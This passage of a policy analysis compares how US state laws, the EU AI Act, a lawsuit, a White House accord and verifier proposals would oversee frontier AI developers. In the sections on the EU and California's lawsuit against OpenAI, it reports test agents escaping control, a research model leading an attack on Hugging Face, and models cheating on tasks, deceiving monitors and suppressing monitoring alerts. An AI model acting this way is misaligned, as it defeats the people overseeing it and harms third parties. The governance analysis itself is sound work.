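OpenAI would not necessarily win in court by showing that it had acted in good faith. SB 53 excuses a false or misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but the law has no such exception for failing to comply with a framework. In contract cases, courts often resolve an ambiguity against the party that wrote the text. A court might treat safety frameworks the same way, since developers write them, but SB 53 does not require it to. That approach would make vague wording riskier for developers and so reduce their incentive to use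 it.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU AI Act has a separate set of rules for general-purpose AI models. It presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

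Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies.

The Code lets signatories set the thresholds themselves but requires them to consider the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. This helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main frameworks each omit at least one of these risks, keep separate documents for their legal duties.

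Signatories must send their frameworks and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. They must use independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. They must submit initial incident reports within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It might, for example, suspect that a developer has underestimated its model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

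1. The Commission can request documents and information. It may talk to the developer informally first. A formal request must state its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines for wrong or misleading answers.
2. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the Commission can evaluate M itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate M to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states.
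3. For the evaluation, it can demand access to M through a programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code.
4. The Commission can then require the developer to comply with its duties. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can require safeguards. It can also restrict M's sale, withdraw M or recall it. If the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding.
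5. It can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading information, refuses access or ignores a required measure. The maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of the developer's annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission can therefore penalize a developer for refusing access to a model, a power that AISI and CAISI lack. It can also act on a risk without proving that the developer broke its own framework, so even a careful company could have to change its safeguards if it set a threshold in the wrong place.

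It is unclear how much the Commission has used these powers. Its requests for information can stay confidential, so it may have acted even if no fine or recall is publicly known.

The Act's duties apply mainly to models that a developer places on the EU market, so a model used only by researchers in California would probably fall outside them. The internal research model that led the attack on Hugging Face may therefore have been outside the Commission's authority. The state laws explicitly cover internal use, but the state receives only a summary of the developer's own assessment.

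| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Setting the limit | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer sets thresholds; the Code names the risks; the Commission can require safeguards |
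| Testing | Developer | Developer | Developer; an auditor checks compliance | Developer; the Commission can run its own evaluation |
| Deciding | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer; the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Disclosing | Framework and model summaries in public; incidents to the state within 15 days | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours | As in New York, plus a redacted audit report | Mostly to the Commission, not the public |
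| Granting access | Developer | Developer | Auditor has a right to necessary material | Commission can demand access |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The size of the penalties matters as well as the powers. For a developer with sales of $500 million a month, a $1 million penalty under the California rule equals less than an hour and a half of sales. A fine of 3 per cent of annual turnover would be $180 million, or about 11 days of sales. If complying with the California rule would delay a release by even a day, the developer could easily make more money by breaking it. Bad publicity and the risk of further lawsuits add to the deterrent.

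### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The complaint is 31 pages long, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). No court has yet ruled on its allegations.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly chose to test such models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safety practices while its models cheated on tasks, tried to deceive monitors and attacked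 third parties.

California makes two claims against OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). One is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is that OpenAI's conduct was a public nuisance, meaning that it affected a community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim seeks penalties directly under SB 53, although the state can sometimes use a breach of another statute to show that a business practice was unlawful.

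Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of "80 known incidents". The number comes from OpenAI, which, according to the complaint, reported to the state over 80 cases in which agents it was testing escaped its control. The cases could range from an agent briefly exceeding its permissions to the Hugging Face attack, and IBTimes UK points out that they were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company pointed to its technical and independent reports, its stronger safeguards and its framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. The reply is partly fair, since Anthropic, Google and AISI had similar accidents. But those accidents don't show that OpenAI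 took reasonable care, and no other organisation is known to have had an attack involving hundreds of agents.

California wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations, that would be only $200,000 per defendant, though it might count many more if it found that OpenAI had misled large numbers of customers. The state's other requests, that OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and that the court order it to change its practices, matter more. Such an order could impose safeguards that OpenAI did not write, which SB 53 does not allow a regulator to do.

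The case also shows that the state can obtain evidence without an AI-specific law. Bonta's office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. Although subpoenas are a strong tool for learning about past conduct, they are poorly suited to finding dangers before release, because investigators usually need to suspect something before they send one.

The complaint refers to OpenAI's own disclosures, including a report that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, so lawyers at other developers might conclude that their companies should publish less. A state could reduce this effect by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for lower penalties. Giving immunity to any company that disclosed a failure would be harder to defend, because a developer could then avoid responsibility for carelessness just by describing it.

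### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to maintain internal controls, use an external auditor and have a board committee oversee the work. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord's promise of an outside auditor resembles the Illinois audit, but the Illinois law gives the auditor a right to evidence, prohibits financial interests between auditor and developer, and penalizes a company that doesn't hire an auditor. The accord gives the government no equivalent power to make a company open its records. Developers keep all five functions, except for whatever they agree to hand over.

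A voluntary promise can still have indirect legal effects. If a company told customers that it had an independent auditor but had never appointed one, a state might sue it for misleading them. California accuses OpenAI of misleading customers with its safety claims. Such a suit would be more likely to succeed over a specific false statement than over a broad promise to maintain good controls. The accord also applies only to the companies that signed it, and they could leave without breaking any law.

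### Proposals for mandatory federal testing

Some federal proposals would require developers to submit frontier models for testing before release, replacing CAISI's voluntary agreements. An earlier Senate bill, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have required developers to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme before deploying an advanced system, with penalties of at least $1 million a day.

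A testing duty would solve the problem of developers refusing to cooperate, and it would apply equally to companies that now submit their models and those that don't. But it would give CAISI authority over a release only if a bad result had consequences. If the law required a test but left the response to the company, the company could still release the model after an alarming result.

Critics also object to fixed deadlines. Suppose CAISI has 30 days to test each model, and the developer may proceed if CAISI hasn't finished by then. CAISI has three teams, each of which needs about a month for a thorough evaluation, and six developers submit models in the same week. Three of the models could go on sale untested without any company breaking the law. A developer might also answer CAISI's questions slowly so that the deadline passes before the evaluation is finished.

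The opposite rule, under which nobody can release a model until CAISI has finished, would delay safe products whenever CAISI was short of staff. Small companies that depended on one product would be harmed most. An administration could also punish a developer by stalling. That risk is plausible after the Commerce Department's dispute with Anthropic in June, whatever the merits of the department's security concerns.

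In the United States, a company can usually begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it files its plan, unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, but it cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it. A law on AI could make a similar distinction. A developer could proceed with a model far below every threshold once the deadline passed, but a model that the developer or CAISI considered close to a dangerous capability would need a completed test first. CAISI could also pause the countdown to the deadline while it waited for access or answers.

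That distinction fails if somebody misjudges, before the full test, which models are close to danger. CAISI could check some of the lower-risk models at random, but it would need a much larger budget to do this for every developer. Congress could charge the developers, as New York and Illinois will to fund their own laws.

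## Who chooses and pays the verifier

In most outside reviews of frontier AI, the developer chooses the verifier (any outside organisation that checks its safety claims). The developer also decides what the verifier can see and whether to invite it back, and sometimes pays it. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI for seven years and now promotes independent audits, pointed out that nobody was forcing the companies to work with outside experts. Illinois will require them to from 2028, but the developer will still hire the auditor. If Congress charged developers a fee and a public body spent the money on testing, no developer could pick its own tester.

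### What an adverse finding costs

Suppose a verifier that is reviewing M finds a serious fault, and can either report it or write a clean report. Let r₁ be the chance that the developer rehires the verifier after a clean report, r₂ the chance after an adverse one, and V the value of the future work. Reporting the fault then costs the verifier (r₁ − r₂)V on average. Hiding it costs qS on average, where q is the chance that somebody discovers the false report and S is the sanction, such as a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of a licence. For a verifier that cares only about money, honesty pays if

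(r₁ − r₂)V < qS

With invented values of 0.9 for r₁, 0.4 for r₂ and $10 million for V, an honest report costs the verifier $5 million. If q is 0.1, the sanction has to exceed $50 million to make honesty more profitable. A small non-profit couldn't pay such a fine, and even the loss of a licence might not be enough. A verifier with five clients on these terms would expect $45 million of future work from them (5 × 0.9 × $10 million), so hiding the fault would still be slightly more profitable.

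The model leaves out professional integrity and reputation. Integrity probably matters a great deal to people who chose this work because they worry about AI. A reputation for strictness can bring in work, because a clean report is worth little to a developer if nobody trusts the verifier. But if developers mainly want a certificate to show regulators, they might prefer a lenient verifier.

Few dishonest reports would be outright lies. A verifier can instead soften a sentence, accept a narrower scope or leave out a test whose result was ambiguous. For these choices, q is much lower, because it is hard to prove afterwards that the verifier did anything wrong.

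### How evaluators pay for their work

METR has avoided the most obvious form of dependence, which is being paid by the developers it evaluates. According to METR, its funders include foundations, individual donors and AISI, and it has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. It refuses even donations from employees of frontier developers, although the companies give it free computing credit. Donations can support a fairly large organisation. In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had received commitments of about $71 million over six months, seven times CAISI's annual budget, though donors may spread the money over several years.

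METR relies on donations rather than fees from developers, but it still needs developers to give it access, as its investigators acknowledged after the Hugging Face attack. For METR, the V in the model is therefore mostly access.

Donors can also create conflicts of interest. AISI, one of METR's funders, planned to have METR review AISI's July incident. Many of METR's other donors presumably give because they fear an AI catastrophe, so an alarming finding might help METR raise money. There is no public evidence that either conflict has influenced METR's work. Because METR has many donors, it is also less dependent on any single funder than a firm that gets most of its income from a few developers.

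Other evaluators depend on developers in different ways.

| Evaluator | Main source of money | What it needs from developers |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations and some public money | Access and free use of models |
| Transluce, for its OpenAI pilot | No fee from OpenAI, which covers computing costs | Access, and approval of each staff member |
| Irregular, Faculty and other commercial firms | Presumably fees from clients, including developers | Contracts and access |
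| AISI and CAISI | Taxpayers | Access to unreleased models |
| European Commission | Taxpayers | Cooperation, which it can enforce with fines |

Small assessors are the least able to refuse a developer's terms. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls current funding brittle because many assessors are small enough to become directly dependent on the companies whose products they assess.

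### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on whether these incentives matter comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and the plants hire and pay the auditors. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a full set of measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost the auditor roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

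Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report on a two-year experiment that they ran with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants. About half kept the old rules, and the researchers randomly chose the rest for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
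- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just below it. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report compliance falsely. Average pollution at the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

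Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the new system probably didn't just attract more honest firms. The result is also fairly encouraging because some psychologists have argued that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

In the model's terms, random assignment brought r₁ and r₂ close together, and repeat visits raised q. But the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They expect the changes to depend on one another, because a plant could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no repeat visits, and auditors could still win business by being known for leniency if assignment weren't random.

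Gujarat could already strike off dishonest auditors and already made plants change audit firms, but the false reports continued. The same failure seems possible in a licensing scheme for AI verifiers if verifiers could lose their licences but nobody checked their work.

Other parts of the experiment would be hard to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, but only a few organisations can test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. A random draw might assign that job to specialists in cyberattacks. A public body could instead choose among the two or three qualified groups. The developer would then have to reveal its most valuable secrets to an organisation it had not chosen, so the public body would also need to enforce strict security.

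The larger difficulty is that AI evaluators have no agreed test for deception, whereas an engineering college could return to the same chimney within days and repeat the reading with the same kind of equipment. If an evaluator's pay depended on agreeing with a second team, it would learn to guess what that team was likely to think. Repeat checks would work better for tests such as cyber scenarios, where another team could run the same attack again and see whether it succeeded.

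Some of Gujarat's auditors apparently invented results. AI evaluators are not known to do this, so a reform may have less dishonesty to remove.

Credit ratings are a closer comparison, because a rating is an expert judgement about a rare failure and only a few agencies supply it. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. That fits the model's prediction about V, although a difference between two ratings doesn't prove which was right.

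### Boeing's employees as the regulator's eyes

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can fly it. But it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays their salaries. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In September 2020, the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the results of a long investigation.

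The investigators found several cases in which these employees failed to pass important safety information to the FAA. In some, an employee raised concerns inside Boeing, including about the flight-control software that later contributed to both crashes, but did not tell the FAA. Boeing did not make adequate changes in response. The investigators concluded that the arrangement created inherent conflicts of interest.

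People who want outside checks on AI often cite aviation as a model. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, observe that if Boeing found a structural problem in testing, it would not be the only one to decide whether the aircraft was ready to fly. (Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private verification of AI, and Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University.) They are right about the law, but the FAA's power to refuse a certificate was of limited use when the people with the most direct access to the evidence worked for the company applying for it.

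An outside verifier is more independent than a Boeing employee was, since it can lose one client and keep the others. The difference shrinks if that client provides most of its income.

### Licensed private verifiers

*Regulatory Markets*, by Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, sets out one of the main proposals for reform. Governments would license private regulators and hold them to public safety standards, and AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. Policy researcher Dean Ball calls his version "private governance". It would be voluntary, and developers that took part would gain protection from lawsuits over some misuse by their users. Fathom has turned the idea into model legislation, in which the licensed bodies are called independent verification organisations (IVOs).

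Supporters of private verification argue that legislators understand frontier AI less well than developers do, and that any detailed rule will soon be out of date. They say private verifiers could adopt better tests as soon as those were ready, and that competition would push them to do so. That seems plausible as long as verifiers compete on quality. If developers choose their own verifier, verifiers may also compete to cause them the least trouble.

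California adopted a mild version when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026 (text in GovBuddy, 2026). An earlier draft would have shielded developers from some civil claims if they met an approved organisation's standards, but the signed law has no such shield. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can apply to become IVOs and when they should lose that status. Hiring an IVO is voluntary. If somebody sues a developer for harm, a court can consider an audit, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

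Under SB 813, an independent verification organization (IVO) may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, provided that the fee doesn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but a developer can still pay this year's fee in full and hire a more agreeable IVO next year. The agency must consider whether an IVO is free from the assessed company's control, and it might restrict such switching, but SB 813 doesn't require it to. IVOs must report each year on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding, but they don't have to report their findings.

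Connecticut created a pilot for up to five independent verification organizations in the spring before Governor Newsom signed California's SB 813, with some help in court for companies they certify. The office of SB 813's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, still calls it the first AI safety law of its kind in the country. On the day he signed it, Newsom also signed a bill that creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, CIO Dive reports.

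SB 813 is voluntary, so the developers that most need an outside check can ignore it. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* largely concedes the general point, saying that voluntary standards bind only those who opt in and that only a government can set a minimum for everyone.

### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require the largest AI developers to retain an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. It covers developers that in the past three years had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed it still in committee in early September.

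The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Unlike an auditor in Illinois, it could object to a threshold that was too high, even if the developer had fully followed its framework. This judgment is imprecise, and two IVOs might reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

IVOs would have a right of access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and their assessments would cover internal use. They would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it would do about any recommendations, and the IVO would have another week to say whether that was enough.

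An adverse report would not by itself stop a release. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for breaches such as denying access or failing to respond, but it doesn't list a penalty for rejecting a recommendation. Later regulations could require some corrections, though. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

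Under the bill, an IVO would normally lose its licence if the models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. It could keep the licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, but the developer had failed to act. This gives IVOs a good reason to record the problems they find. It might also encourage them to list every conceivable fault to protect themselves, which would make the serious warnings harder to spot.

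On the other hand, the bill protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This makes sense because one lawsuit could bankrupt a small verifier, and few would take the job without protection. But it lowers S, so deterrence has to come mostly from the threat of losing the licence.

The developer would still choose its independent verification organization (IVO). Few companies are large enough for the bill to cover, so an IVO that lost one as a client would lose a large part of its income. The bill requires a separate yearly compliance audit and bans tying the auditor's pay to the result, but it leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Commerce Department. It also requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on how independent the IVOs are.

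Brundage and colleagues suggest several measures that the department could adopt. They want standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accountants in the United States, and urge research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

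### Insurers instead of hired verifiers

The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, thinks the proposals for independent verification organisations (IVOs) share a basic flaw. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute, argues that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them, giving the certifiers a financial reason to be lenient. The essay proposes that the law require developers to carry liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own money.

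Suppose an insurer covers a developer for $1 billion of harm, thinks the chance of a full claim is 1 per cent a year, and charges $10 million a year to break even. If the true chance is 2 per cent, it loses $10 million a year on average, so it has good reason to estimate the risk accurately. Insurers also gain if the policyholder becomes safer after buying the policy. The Institute for Law and AI gives the example of car insurers, which offer safety training and use devices that monitor how people drive.

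However, the developer would presumably choose its insurer too, and would look for a low premium. An insurer that underestimated the risk might win the business and take a long time to discover its mistake. In the example, a developer with a 2 per cent yearly risk has about an 82 per cent chance of going ten years without a claim (0.98¹⁰), against about 90 per cent for one with a 1 per cent risk. Ten years without a claim would therefore give the insurer very little evidence of which risk it had covered. The damage from the worst catastrophes could also exceed the insurer's assets, in which case it would not bear the full cost of its error.

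Supporters of IVOs rely mainly on competition and the threat of losing the licence. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act because the government could revoke a licence when a verifier's work does not hold up in practice. The experience in Gujarat suggests that these are weak safeguards unless somebody regularly checks the verifiers' work. The bill would let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. If the department did so often, at random and with a different IVO, q would rise. In the invented example, raising q from 0.1 to 0.5 would cut the necessary sanction from $50 million to $10 million, well below the $45 million the verifier would lose with its licence. The bill doesn't require the department to use the power in this way.

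An argument by Freedman and Hadfield bears on the Institute's proposal, though they weren't responding to it. They think independent verification has to come before insurance, because insurers now have no trusted outside assessment on which to base a price. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports this for businesses that use AI. Their insurers can't see which models they run or whether the controls they claim to have exist. CSIS adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify such claims.

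The two proposals could work together if insurers, rather than developers, hired the verifiers. An insurer would want an accurate report because it has to pay when a verifier misses something, so an adverse finding would no longer put the verifier's next contract at risk. The insurer could also make access to models, records and staff a condition of cover. If the law required developers to be insured, they could not easily refuse that access.
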